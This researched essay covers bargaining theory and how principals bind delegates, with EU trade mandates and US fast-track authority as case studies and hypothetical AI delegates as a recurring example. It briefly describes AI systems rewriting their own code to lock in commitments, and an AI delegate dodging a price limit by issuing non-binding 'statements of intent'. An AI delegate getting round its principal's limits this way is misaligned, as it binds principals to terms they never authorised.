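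Leventoğlu and Tarar are less optimistic because they let the parties keep bargaining after their demands clash. According to Dutta (2023), the waste in their model disappears only as the parties become almost perfectly patient. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* extends the one-round model to repeated rounds and finds that agreement can be immediate or delayed. Bargainers agree at once if they would drop any plan for delay once they saw that both could gain by doing so. Others may begin with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds.

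A delegate with a hard limit in code doesn't fit these models well, because they allow retreat at a penalty and it can't retreat at all. Its principal therefore can't rely on a rising penalty for retreat to restrain the other side's demands. If one side's limit claims 70 of the 100, the other side's best reply is to claim 30, but limits of 50 and 50 or 20 and 80 are also best replies to each other. The theory doesn't predict which pair the principals will choose, and if each sets a limit of 70 expecting the other to claim 30, their delegates will fail to agree.

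Commitments that hardly ever hold can still affect the terms of a deal. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, publicly assured Greeks that there was no chance his government would give way on pensions and labor issues in its talks with creditors. Two months later he accepted an agreement that crossed nearly all of his red lines in return for 86 billion euros. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a government would draw lines that few observers believed. In Tatur's model, both sides always try to commit to a price, but each attempt has only a small chance of binding the side that makes it, and the other side can't check whether it has. Their proposals differ slightly, and they nearly always compromise somewhere in between. The side whose attempt is more likely to bind gets the larger share. By this logic, an AI delegate's red line could improve its terms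 even if the counterparty knows that such delegates usually give way.

### Two sealed numbers

Suppose each principal gives its delegate a single number that the other principal can't see. If the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, the sale closes at the midpoint between them. Otherwise there is no sale. The delegates only compare the two numbers, so they can't talk or make threats, and nobody can trick or persuade them. Chatterjee and Samuelson analyzed this rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

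Let *v* be the buyer's reservation value and *c* the seller's. Each principal knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both principals wrote down their true values, a sale would go through whenever *v* was greater than *c*. The average joint surplus would be 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero.

But honesty isn't in either principal's interest. A buyer with a value of 0.9 who faces an honest seller gains 0.2025 on average by writing a limit of 0.9, and 0.27 by writing 0.6. Writing the lower limit loses some deals but reduces the price of the rest. A tight limit works here even if no one sees it, unlike the bicycle seller's hidden floor, because the limit is used to calculate the price.

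The best number for the buyer balances two effects. Suppose the buyer raises the number *b* by a tiny amount. This closes a few more sales, each worth *v* − *b* to the buyer, but it also adds half of the increase to the price of every sale that would have closed anyway. If the seller's numbers are spread evenly upward from 1/4, as they turn out to be, the effects balance when

*v* − *b* = ½(*b* − ¼), which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

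The same reasoning leads the seller to write 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Each formula is the best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. According to Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, it is also the most efficient equilibrium that the rule allows.

| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Possible surplus | Buyer writes | Seller writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
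| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.683 | 0.383 | sale at 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.617 | 0.583 | sale at 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.617 | 0.650 | no sale |

The numbers cross only if 2(*v* − *c*)/3 is at least 1/6, so a sale needs a surplus of at least 1/4. To find the average surplus, write *g* for the gain *v* − *c*. Positive gains have density 1 − *g*, because large gains need an unusually high *v* and an unusually low *c*. The average is then

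∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, taken from *g* = 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64.

That is 84% of the 1/6 that honest numbers would have produced. A worthwhile sale is possible for half of all pairs of principals, but only 9/32 of all pairs complete one. The missed sales, 7/32 of all pairs, are almost half of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible surplus, because the rule loses the sales with the least to gain.

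The delegates have done exactly what their principals told them, and all of the strategic behavior now happens when the principals set the limits. A cleverer bargaining procedure wouldn't fix this. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two values are private and independent, and the parties can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ausubel and colleagues show that such a procedure can achieve at most 84% of the possible gains from trade.

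Competition makes the loss much smaller. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, and the share of the surplus they lose in proportion to 1/*m*². Ten times as many traders would cut that share roughly a hundredfold. So sealed limits should do the least harm when an agent buys printer paper from one of many suppliers, and the most in a merger or peace treaty, where each side has nobody else to deal with.

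Even the 84% depends on the principals walking away from deals they know are worthwhile. In the last row of the table, anyone who knows the formulas can work out from the two numbers that the values are 0.8 and 0.6. If the principals see the numbers after the sale fails, both will want to send their delegates back to agree on a price of 0.7. But if they expect a second round, they have less reason to write a generous number in the first.

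### Racing to commit first

If the first visible commitment wins, each side wants to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could commit before they have thought carefully about the terms. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to any firm commitment it learns of in time, because a poor deal is better than none, and it expects similar agents to give way to its own commitments. Learning about the other side is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment it would then have to accept.

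In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit early on to resisting and punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a conflict that neither wants. People seldom manage to bind themselves so completely, but an AI system might do it by changing its own code. Kokotajlo presented these claims as tentative, and they concern idealized agents more than any system now on sale.

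A milder version of this race to commit first could still affect ordinary principals. A committed limit works best for a buyer who already knows roughly what the seller will accept, but a race rewards buyers for committing before they find out. A protective limit doesn't help against a faster opponent either. If the seller commits to 19 first, a buyer's delegate with a ceiling of 20 will pay 19.

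A bargainer can make racing unprofitable by sometimes rejecting high demands. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 and the responder considers 5 each fair. The responder accepts a fixed demand for 6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other party averages slightly less than 5. It accepts a demand for 9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. The other party then never gains by demanding more than 5, provided it knows of this policy before it makes its demand. But the policy is itself a commitment, and the responder loses some deals that would have been better than nothing.

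The policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement about fairness. If both parties think they deserve 5.5, each thinks the other deserves 4.5 and accepts a demand for 5.5 with a probability just below 82%. They sometimes lose the deal, but the disagreement doesn't escalate.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.) Days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that a small overlap between two commitments need not escalate into disaster.

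### Changing both delegates' instructions

Principals who foresee a clash could agree to make it less costly, most obviously by skipping the contest and selling the house at 17. But a buyer who is confident that the seller will wait expects to gain 5 and has no reason to accept 3. The seller may be just as confident that the buyer will wait. Even a principal with doubts has reason to pretend to be confident to get better terms.

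Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to get around this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. According to *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), the principals in this framework judge outcomes by their own preferences, while the delegates can act on different scores.

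In a simple version of the house example, the delegates report their choices to a program that carries out the sale, so they don't bind anyone directly. Both principals tell their delegates to treat a clash as a lost sale worth nothing, but they arrange for the program to sell the house at 17 if one occurs. The table gives the buyer's side first.

| Delegates' choices | Scores the delegates act on | Principals' actual gains |
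|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer's commits | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Only the seller's commits | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both commit | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The delegates face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Neither principal does worse in any row than without the arrangement. If each delegate commits two-thirds of the time, as in the letter example, each principal's average gain rises from 1.67 to 3. The principals don't have to agree on who would have won the original contest.

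The arrangement works only if both principals bind themselves to the sale at 17 and the delegates still act as though a clash would lose the sale. More generally, the theory assumes that players never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally, in terms of how outcomes in one game correspond to outcomes in the other. This assumption seems plausible for a simple program, but a language model might behave differently when the wording changes and the scores don't, in which case the guarantee fails.

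A more serious difficulty is that the principals choose the delegates, and once a clash costs them nothing, each principal does better with a delegate that always commits. In the right-hand column, such a delegate gains 5 rather than 3 if the other delegate waits, and 3 rather than 1 if the other commits. If both principals switch to such delegates, every sale closes at 17. The change is not safe for the buyer who was rightly confident of gaining 5, because that buyer now gets 3. The arrangement works only if the principals can't replace their delegates or rewrite their mandates after agreeing to it.

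*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes delegates, written as programs, that can renegotiate wasteful outcomes themselves. Each has a default choice and may also have a renegotiation procedure. If both have the procedure and their defaults lead to a wasteful result, they switch to one that is better for both. Here too, a principal who expects this switch may write a more aggressive default.

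In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider players who respond to their true payoffs. A new game keeps a player's incentives the same only if it multiplies all of that player's payoffs by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede, because swerving always gives a higher payoff, but conceding produces a total of 8, while the usual outcomes total at most 6.

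The drivers can therefore agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and let a contract decide what they actually do. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in compensation, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "swerve", the second concedes and they split the 8 equally. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a real crash with probability 5/12 and 3 each otherwise, for an average of −2. This moves every payoff halfway toward 5 without changing anyone's incentives. The contract has to keep some risk of a crash, because otherwise both drivers would write "dare".

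The house sale has no such room, because three of its four outcomes already share out the whole surplus of 6. In those outcomes, the parties can't raise one side's gain without lowering the other's. With those gains fixed, the single rule forces the payoff from a clash to stay at zero as well. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve such cases by bringing in an outsider. For example, an investor could pay the buyer and the seller 1 each before the delegates choose. If the delegates then clash, the house sells anyway and the investor collects the entire gain of 6. Both principals end up 1 better off in every case, and their incentives don't change. The investor pays 2 and, with a 4/9 chance of a clash, collects 2.67 on average.

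However, the investor would have to trust the buyer and seller, who could privately agree to have their delegates wait, and then keep the 2 and never pay anything back. They also know more about their delegates than the investor does, so an offer to sell this contract may be a sign that a clash is unlikely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made safe improvements more frequent and larger in randomly generated games. But one game can have several safe improvements that favor different sides. In the Chicken example, another contract would give the second driver 2 more in every outcome and the first driver nothing extra. Both drivers prefer some contract to none, so they must bargain over which one to sign, and either could try to get the contract they prefer by committing first.

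## The diplomatic record: Council mandates to the European Commission

The European Union's member states have bargained over trade since 1958 through a shared delegate, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive body. The Commission's principal is the Council, in which ministers from the member states vote. The Council can set written limits before talks begin, and the counterparty usually knows a good deal about those limits and the governments behind them.

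### How the Council instructs the Commission

Articles 207 and 218 of the EU treaty set out the steps for negotiating trade agreements. The Commission recommends opening talks and, in practice, also drafts its own proposed mandate. The Council authorizes the talks and may add negotiating directives, the written instructions that contain any limits. The Commission then negotiates in consultation with a special committee of national officials, and reports to that committee and to the European Parliament. The Council decides whether to sign the agreement and, once Parliament has consented, whether to conclude it. Parliament gained this veto over trade agreements under the Lisbon Treaty of 2009.

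The Council usually needs only a qualified majority, now 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. It must be unanimous for association agreements, which set up close and lasting ties with another country, and for agreements on trade in some sensitive services.

The European Court of Justice has partly settled how tightly the directives bind the Commission. In 2013 the Council authorized talks with Australia on linking the EU and Australian carbon markets, and added that the committee of national officials, or the Council itself, would set "detailed negotiating positions" during the talks. The Commission sued, and the Court struck those words out in *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015). The Commission must comply with the Council's directives, and the Council can demand a written report after every session, but the Council can't dictate the Commission's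 position from one session to the next. Poland had argued for tighter control because rejecting a finished deal would, it said, damage relations with the other country. The Council had also asked the Court to keep the directives out of its public documents, but the Court refused.

Staying within the directives doesn't entitle the Commission to sign. *On Conferral, Institutional Balance and Non-binding International Agreements* discusses a second case, in which the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a memorandum with Switzerland. According to a Council of the EU paper on that judgment, the Council still has to judge whether the result serves the EU's interests, even if the text matches the earlier mandate. This protects the EU if its reservation value changes during the talks, but it also means the counterparty can't treat the mandate as a promise. The Council's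 main safeguard is its power to refuse the final text, because a treaty concluded in breach of the EU's own procedure would in principle still bind the EU, as *Treaty making by the European Union* notes.

The political scientist Sophie Meunier, in *What Single Voice?* (2000), describes a looser practice in which some mandates list acceptable concessions and others require negotiators to do the best they can. Governments also look for consensus even when a majority would be enough. In 1994, only 14% of the legislation the Council adopted went to a formal vote with objections or abstentions.

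The negotiators have long complained about the arrangement. Hugo Paemen, the EU's chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986 to 1993), said that it left him little to offer, slowed him in the final hours, and kept him from hiding his bottom line because governments revealed their positions in Council meetings. A protective limit has this last problem when the counterparty can see it. Meunier asked whether the same rigidity might sometimes help the EU, as Schelling's argument suggests.

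### Two models of the mandate

Suppose the United States wants the EU to cut its farm subsidies by 100%. Five member states with equal votes would prefer cuts of 5, 20, 25, 30 and 40%. If the talks fail, nothing changes.

In Meunier's model, the EU concedes only what its decisive member state prefers. Under unanimity, that is the most reluctant state, so the United States gets a cut of 5%. If four votes out of five are enough, the United States gets a cut of 20%. A veto and a narrow mandate therefore make the EU a tough bargainer when it is defending its own policy, which Meunier calls the "conservative" case, but they also make breakdown more likely.

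In the "reformist" case, the EU wants the other side to change its policy. The other side can keep that policy, so it gets its preferred outcome whatever rules the EU follows. Unanimity works against the EU here, because one member state sympathetic to the other side can stop the demand before talks start. Meunier suggests that the other side could win over such a government with a large public purchase or a concession on defense.

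Crombez and Van Gestel (2011), two economists at KU Leuven, reached different conclusions about who gains from these limits. *The Treaty of Lisbon and European Union Trade Policy* assumes that a government accepts any result closer to its preferred policy than the current policy is. The member state that prefers 20% would therefore accept anything up to 40% rather than no deal. If the Commission prefers 35%, it can propose that and four of the five states will approve it.

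Now give Parliament a veto and suppose it prefers 15%. It will accept at most 30%, so the Commission has to settle for 30%.

| Model and rule | Cut that the United States obtains |
|---|---|
| Meunier, unanimity | 5% |
| Meunier, four votes of five | 20% |
| Crombez and Van Gestel, no vote in Parliament | 35% |
| Crombez and Van Gestel, Parliament can veto | 30% |

Crombez and Van Gestel conclude that Parliament's veto doesn't strengthen the Commission's bargaining position, contrary to what Putnam's work on two-level games would suggest. The Commission already had all the bargaining power it could use, and the veto only removed options. But the United States also gets less than before, so the veto has increased the EU's bargaining power by Meunier's measure, which is how little the other side obtains. Whether the veto helped "the EU" therefore depends on whether one considers the interests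 of the Commission or those of a member state that wanted a small cut.

In this model, the mandate gives the Council limited protection. The Council can amend the Commission's draft mandate only by unanimity, so it can rule out a deal only if every government thinks it worse than some other attainable deal. In the example, that excludes cuts below 5%. Crombez and Van Gestel describe this as equivalent to a right to amend the final agreement, which the Council otherwise lacks because any change would require reopening the talks. The mandate does not protect a government that is outvoted on it.

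The mandate can also get the Commission a better deal. Suppose the EU wants a trading partner to cut subsidies, and the partner would prefer a cut of 5%. In Meunier's model the result is 5%. In the KU Leuven model, the Commission can ask for a mandate that forbids any deal below 10%. The partner is no worse off with 10% than with no deal, so it accepts. The Commission, as delegate, has drafted its own committed limit. But all five governments in the example would rather have 5% than nothing, so the partner may expect them to issue a new mandate if talks break down. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Crombez and Van Gestel did not test the model, because the EU had concluded only one trade agreement, with South Korea, since the Lisbon Treaty.

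### The farm deal that France reopened

The Uruguay Round nearly failed over agriculture. In 1987 the United States demanded an end to all farm subsidies by 2000, while the European Community offered only reductions. France was the most determined defender of the existing system.

In May 1992 the Council reformed its farm policy, and European officials presented the reform as the most they could concede. They were trying to limit their own room to concede by agreeing among themselves first. The United States called the reform an internal European matter and would not treat it as a limit. It then threatened a 200% tariff on $300 million of European food from 5 December. It chose mainly French products and some German and Italian ones, hoping that other governments would press France.

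On 18 and 19 November, at Blair House in Washington, the Commission's negotiators agreed to cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21% and spending on them by 36% over six years. They also accepted a 20% cut in internal price support. France accused them of exceeding their mandate. Every other government except Ireland's thought the deal legitimate. Meunier attributes the deal to the negotiators' broad instructions and the weakened threat of a national veto.

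France spent most of 1993 trying to get that veto back. A new government took office in March after campaigning against the deal, Belgium offered support in June, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, came to support France in late August. On 20 September, 35 ministers met and asked for "clarification" of the agreement. They gave the Commission no new mandate, but they decided to monitor the talks constantly and approve the final result by consensus, so any government could now block it.

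The United States reopened the deal after insisting that it never would. The revised terms of 6 December 1993 extended the timetable for export cuts from six years to nine and used a later base period, which let the Community export another eight million tons of grain.

If France was right about the mandate, the limit failed in 1992, and the Commission then won better terms under a tighter one in 1993. Meunier credits the restored veto. But the American negotiators also faced a deadline of 15 December, when their special authority from Congress ran out. Kohl's change of mind also altered both what Germany wanted and the rule for approving a deal. Meunier's model treats governments' preferences as fixed, so this case can't separate the effect of the veto from that of the new German position. The case does show that a counterparty who has reached a deal with the delegate may have to bargain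 again with the principal.

### Approaching governments one at a time

American officials have repeatedly bypassed the Commission and approached member governments. In 1990 the Community adopted a rule for public contracts in water, energy, transport and telecommunications that gave European bidders a 3% price advantage and let buyers reject bids with less than half European content. The Commission wanted to trade this rule for changes to the Buy American Act, which gave American bidders an advantage of 6 to 12% on federal purchases.

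Threats of sanctions produced only a partial agreement in April 1993. Germany had opposed the European rule from the start, and in June American officials revealed that Germany had quietly agreed to ignore it for telecommunications, citing a German–American treaty of 1954. The Commission called the side deal illegal. The Community was able to disregard the deal and carry on because it needed only a qualified majority; under unanimity, Germany could have ended the effort alone. In the April 1994 agreement, the United States accepted several European demands, while the Community withheld the telecommunications concessions that the Americans wanted most.

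This outcome is more favorable to the EU than Meunier's reformist case predicts. Meunier explains that the EU had changed what would happen without a deal by creating a new barrier that hurt American firms.

The Commission initially had no common mandate to negotiate on aviation. The United States wanted "open skies" agreements, which remove limits on routes and fares, but France, Germany and Britain resisted. The United States therefore signed with the Netherlands in September 1992 and then with other small countries, hoping that the competition would push the large ones to follow. In 1995 the EU's transport commissioner asked six governments not to sign. The Council gave the Commission a mandate in June 1996, but it covered only secondary subjects such as reservation systems. The Commission needed a new mandate to discuss traffic rights, the main issue, and by then the Americans already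 had much of what they wanted.

The voting rule determines which government a counterparty needs to persuade. When a decision requires unanimity, the counterparty can block a demand by persuading only the friendliest government, but to get a concession it has to change the most hostile government's position, as the tariffs on French food were meant to do.

### No farm tariffs: the 2019 mandates

On 15 April 2019 the Council authorized two narrow negotiations with the United States, one on ending tariffs on industrial goods and one on letting each side certify that products meet the other's standards (EUbusiness, *EU backs start of trade talks with United States*, 2019). The directives excluded agricultural tariffs. According to a statement from the Luxembourg government, the EU would conclude a deal only if the United States ended its measures against European steel and aluminum.

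The Council also declared an older mandate obsolete. That mandate had authorized talks on a much broader agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, and if it had stayed in force, the Americans could have asked the Commission to negotiate under it instead. France had pressed for a clear break with the old talks, according to Agence Europe's *Trade negotiation mandates validated by member states despite opposition of France*. France still opposed the new mandates, but the Council adopted them.

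The Commission made no farm concessions under these mandates, but the two sides didn't reach an industrial agreement either. In 2024 the EU still charged duties on 34% of American industrial products, according to Magaldi Sardella and Mantuano's *An Agreement in Name Only* (2026). Excluding agriculture may have left the United States with too little reason to sign, but the steel dispute could have prevented a deal by itself.

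### "Upholding" access: the 2020 mandate for Britain

In February 2020 the Council unanimously adopted its mandate for talks on the future relationship with the United Kingdom, which had just left the EU. Peers (2020), in *Negotiating the future relationship between the UK and EU*, compared the Commission's draft with the final text and found that the governments had tightened the draft in two places. On fishing, they wanted to uphold the existing access of EU boats to British waters. On fair competition, they added that British standards should correspond to the EU's over time, "with Union standards as a reference point." Peers thought either subject could make the talks fail.

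The mandate also excluded Gibraltar, which could have a separate agreement only with Spain's prior consent. It allowed the Commission to negotiate an association agreement, which would give each member state a veto. In Meunier's terms, the Commission's hands were about as tied as they could be. The text was public, so anyone in London could read the limits.

The EU moved its limits on fishing and competition anyway. In the treaty agreed that December, it gave up a quarter, by value, of its boats' quotas in British waters over five and a half years. Britain accepted common principles on subsidies but kept its own system for applying them, although the mandate had called for EU state aid law to apply there. The EU's governments approved the result. Either they had committed to a limit and retreated from it, or they had learned during the year that a breakdown would hurt them more than they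 had thought. It is impossible to tell which from the texts alone, and Britain had the same difficulty during the talks.

### Governments write mandates with the talks in view

Counting how many limits held is a poor way to judge whether they helped, because governments choose limits partly by guessing what the other side will accept. A limit based on a good guess holds without having changed anything. When governments ask for more than they expect to get, we can learn little from a retreat about whether the limit improved the final terms. The count is even less reliable because the Commission helps draft its own mandates and can avoid limits it expects to break.

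Some of the most informative negotiations also never take place. Meunier found no case in which the EU sought to change another country's policy under unanimity. The model explains this absence, since a single government can block the demand before talks begin. The record therefore omits the harm that rigid mandates do in such cases.

The rest happens in private. Frennhoff Larsén's *The EU in International Negotiations* relies on 48 confidential interviews with officials, politicians and diplomats, including some from the EU's negotiating partners. Such interviews can reveal a lot about how talks went, but a negotiator who told the other side that the mandate left no room to move has some reason to tell a researcher the same thing. Historians also can't randomly assign different mandates to people in the same bargain, as an experimenter can.

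### Mercosur: a veto that disappeared

The EU's talks with Mercosur, a bloc that includes Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, began in 1999 and took 26 years and 45 rounds. France led the opposition when draft texts appeared in 2019, mainly on agricultural and environmental grounds. The original package needed unanimity and ratification in every member state.

The Commission then split the Mercosur agreement. *The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition* (Spisak, 2026) reports that Commission lawyers wanted to shield the trade provisions from national vetoes, so they put them into a separate interim agreement that the Council could approve by qualified majority. The Council approved it in January 2026, with France, Poland, Ireland, Austria and Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining.

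By then, France had lost the veto that may have led the South Americans to make concessions. A counterparty judging a limit of this kind needs to know both the ratification rule and who can change it. In this case, the delegate could change it by repackaging the deal.

The Commission also bargained with its own principals, offering assurances to wavering governments and earmarking an extra €45 billion in future support for farmers. The agreement limits the lower tariff on beef to 99,000 tons, about 1% of what the EU eats in a year, and phases in this quota over five years.

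Days after the Council's vote, a narrow majority in Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether the split was lawful, a request that could delay ratification by up to two years. In February 2026 Spisak saw the EU as able either to wait for the Court or to apply the trade provisions provisionally, which the treaties allow even without a vote in Parliament. Spisak warned that doing so without a vote would badly damage relations with Parliament. The wider worry is that partners will conclude that the EU cannot keep its promises.

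### A deal without a mandate

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Trump announced a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, on 27 July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) followed on 21 August. The EU would drop its remaining tariffs on American industrial goods and admit more American seafood and farm products. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

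According to Magaldi Sardella and Mantuano, the Council had issued no negotiating directives for this deal and had set up no special committee. They argue that Article 218 required both, and that the member states were presented with a finished deal. Philipp Reinhold argues instead, in Verfassungsblog's *Avoiding the Turnberry Trap* (2026), that the Article 218 procedure doesn't apply because the joint statement is a political agreement with no binding force.

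The treaty partly supports each side. Article 207 refers to directives that the Council "may" issue, which suggests that it can choose to issue none, but the article requires a special committee for trade agreements. The Swiss memorandum was also non-binding, yet the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to sign it in *Council v Commission* (2016), so Reinhold's point about binding force doesn't settle the matter. According to the Council's paper on that judgment, the Commission can't rely on positions the Council has taken in other contexts. The 2019 mandates would therefore not have authorized the 2025 statement even if its terms had matched them.

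The 2025 statement did not match the Council's 2019 mandate, which had excluded farm tariffs and made any deal conditional on an end to the American measures on steel. The statement covered some farm products, though the European Commission told the French National Assembly that sensitive ones were left out. The United States had doubled its steel tariffs to 50% in June and kept them. Some promises also exceeded the Commission's powers. The law firm Covington's *US-EU trade framework* (2025) points out that the Commission cannot make European companies invest $600 billion in the United States.

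A non-binding deal had some appeal for the Commission. Friends of Europe's *Turnberry* cites Parliament's power to reject a binding agreement as one reason the EU would be in no hurry to sign one. AI delegates could avoid a limit in the same way. If a program blocks only binding acceptances above a set price, a delegate could still issue a "statement of intent" at any price, and the principal might then find it hard to back out.

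The EU still needed legislation to lower its tariffs, so Parliament had a say after all. Parliament stopped work on the bill in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, and again in February, after the US Supreme Court struck down many existing American tariffs. In March it adopted a position under which the EU's cuts would take effect only if the United States kept its promises.

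In early May, Trump threatened a 25% tariff on European cars unless the EU implemented the deal by 4 July (Corlin, 2026). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, who were already in talks, agreed on a text two weeks later, and the threat may have hurried them. The threat was aimed at the people who had to approve the deal, since the Commission had nothing left to concede.

The legislation lets the Commission suspend the EU's concessions if imports surge and seriously harm European producers. The Commission can also withdraw concessions on steel and aluminum if the United States hasn't lowered its tariffs on those metals to 15% by the end of 2026. The main tariff cuts expire at the end of 2029. Parliament could amend the EU's side of the deal because it required ordinary legislation, whereas Parliament could only have accepted or rejected a treaty negotiated by the Commission.

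## The legislative record: fast-track authority in the United States

A country that signs a trade agreement with the American president may still have to bargain with Congress. The president negotiates, but the Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs and foreign commerce. Most large agreements therefore need a new law, and Congress can normally amend a bill freely. For roughly 30 of the years between 1975 and 2021, Congress promised not to amend these bills. This procedure was called fast track until 2002, when Congress renamed it trade promotion authority, partly because the old name had a bad reputation.

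### Instructions first, then a promise

Congress begins by passing a law that lists what it wants from future agreements, such as lower barriers to farm exports or stronger protection for patents. *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (Hornbeck and Cooper, 2010) describes the steps in the 2002 version. The president had to give Congress 90 days' notice before opening talks and another 90 before signing. After signing, the president sent Congress the final text and a bill to put it into effect. Committees had 45 working days to consider the bill, and the full chamber then had 15 more to vote on it. Nobody could amend it, and it needed only a simple majority in each chamber.

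Unlike a red line, which limits what the delegate can concede, a promise not to amend limits what the principal can demand afterwards. In the house sale, a ceiling of 16 (again in thousands of dollars) stops the buyer's delegate from agreeing to 17, but the buyer's board can still respond to a contract for 16 by asking for 15. If the board has promised not to amend, it must either buy at 16 or go without the house.

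The instructions to the president are looser than a red line. Under the 2015 version, an agreement only had to "make progress" toward the objectives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). Congress also had trouble supervising the talks. Hornbeck and Cooper cite interviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, in which most of the congressional staff said that meetings with the negotiators often left them too little time to influence the talks and that they didn't always see last-minute changes.

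The promise can also stop Congress from making changes that nearly all its members want. The Senate Finance Committee unanimously supported an addition to the bill implementing an agreement with Oman. The administration left it out, citing the fast-track rule that such bills may contain only what is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the agreement, and the bill passed without it.

### The concession that Congress didn't deliver

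Congress didn't need this promise while trade talks were mainly about tariffs. From 1934, it let the president negotiate tariff cuts within limits it had set in advance and put those cuts into effect by proclamation, so trading partners didn't have to wait for another vote.

This arrangement broke down in the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of 1963 to 1967, because the negotiators also discussed other trade barriers. One was the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imported chemicals. Suppose a foreign dye cost $1.00 a pound and the American equivalent cost $1.60. A 40% tariff would normally add 40 cents, but under this system customs officers charged 40% of the American price, or 64 cents. The American team tentatively agreed to abolish the system if Congress approved, and the chemical industry lobbied hard against the change, as The Harvard Crimson reported in 1967.

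The United States also signed a code with 17 other countries on antidumping duties, which governments charge on imports sold below their home-market price. The U.S. Tariff Commission (1968) examined a Senate resolution declaring that the code conflicted with American law and should take effect only when Congress passed legislation.

Congress had warned in 1966 that it opposed commitments of this kind without its approval, so the negotiators could see the limit on their authority. They made the commitments anyway, and Congress did not deliver the chemical concession. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this upset the balance of the deal and that the Americans had to develop fast track before the next round (openparliament.ca, 2013).

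The Trade Act of 1974 introduced the fast-track procedure. In its report on the bill, the Senate Finance Committee said that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance that Congress would consider agreements "within a definite time-frame." The partners wanted a vote by a known date as well as protection from amendments.

### Why a partner might refuse to start

Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2018), in *Fast-Track Authority*, explain why a small country may need Congress's promise not to amend a trade agreement before it will negotiate. The country's companies may start preparing for the American market during the talks, which weakens its bargaining position.

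Suppose a trading partner's exporters spend 30 on equipment that is useful only for meeting American requirements. The agreement would bring them 50 in extra profit, for a net gain of 20. Once they have bought the equipment, Congress amends the agreement so that it brings them only 10. They now lose 20 if their government accepts the amendment and 30 if it refuses, so it accepts. A government that foresees this will stay out of the talks. A promise not to amend can therefore benefit both countries, even though it removes an option that Congress would later like to use.

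Congress may also have a domestic reason to bind itself. *When is it Optimal to Delegate* models members of Congress as competing to win protection for the industries in their own districts. In the model, giving up the power to amend prevents a contest that would leave them worse off. This would be a reason to adopt fast track even if foreign governments didn't care about it.

The promise probably reduces American negotiators' leverage somewhat. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, but a fast-track bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber. Putnam's argument about ratification implies that a negotiator whose deals are easier to approve has a weaker excuse for refusing a concession. Fast track may bring a reluctant partner into the talks but make that partner's demands harder for American negotiators to resist.

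### Was the president's position firm?

Schelling used American negotiations over tariffs and foreign aid as an example of how a constraint can help a negotiator. If the president is free to accept any terms, other governments may hold out because they believe the United States would rather concede than end the talks. If a law limits the president, and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it, the other side can see that the president's position is firm.

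Schelling wrote this in 1956, when the law limited the president's tariff authority. The 2015 law still had such limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), it let the president cut existing tariffs by up to 50%, with some restrictions, without another vote. A 10% tariff could fall to 5%, but a partner who wanted 4% would need Congress to act, which is close to the situation Schelling described.

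The rest of fast track gives the argument little support, because general objectives leave the president a lot of room to concede. The firmest limit was the authority's expiry date, but when the Uruguay Round ran late, Congress moved it from June 1991 to June 1993 and then to April 1994. Other governments had good reason to expect another extension if an agreement was close.

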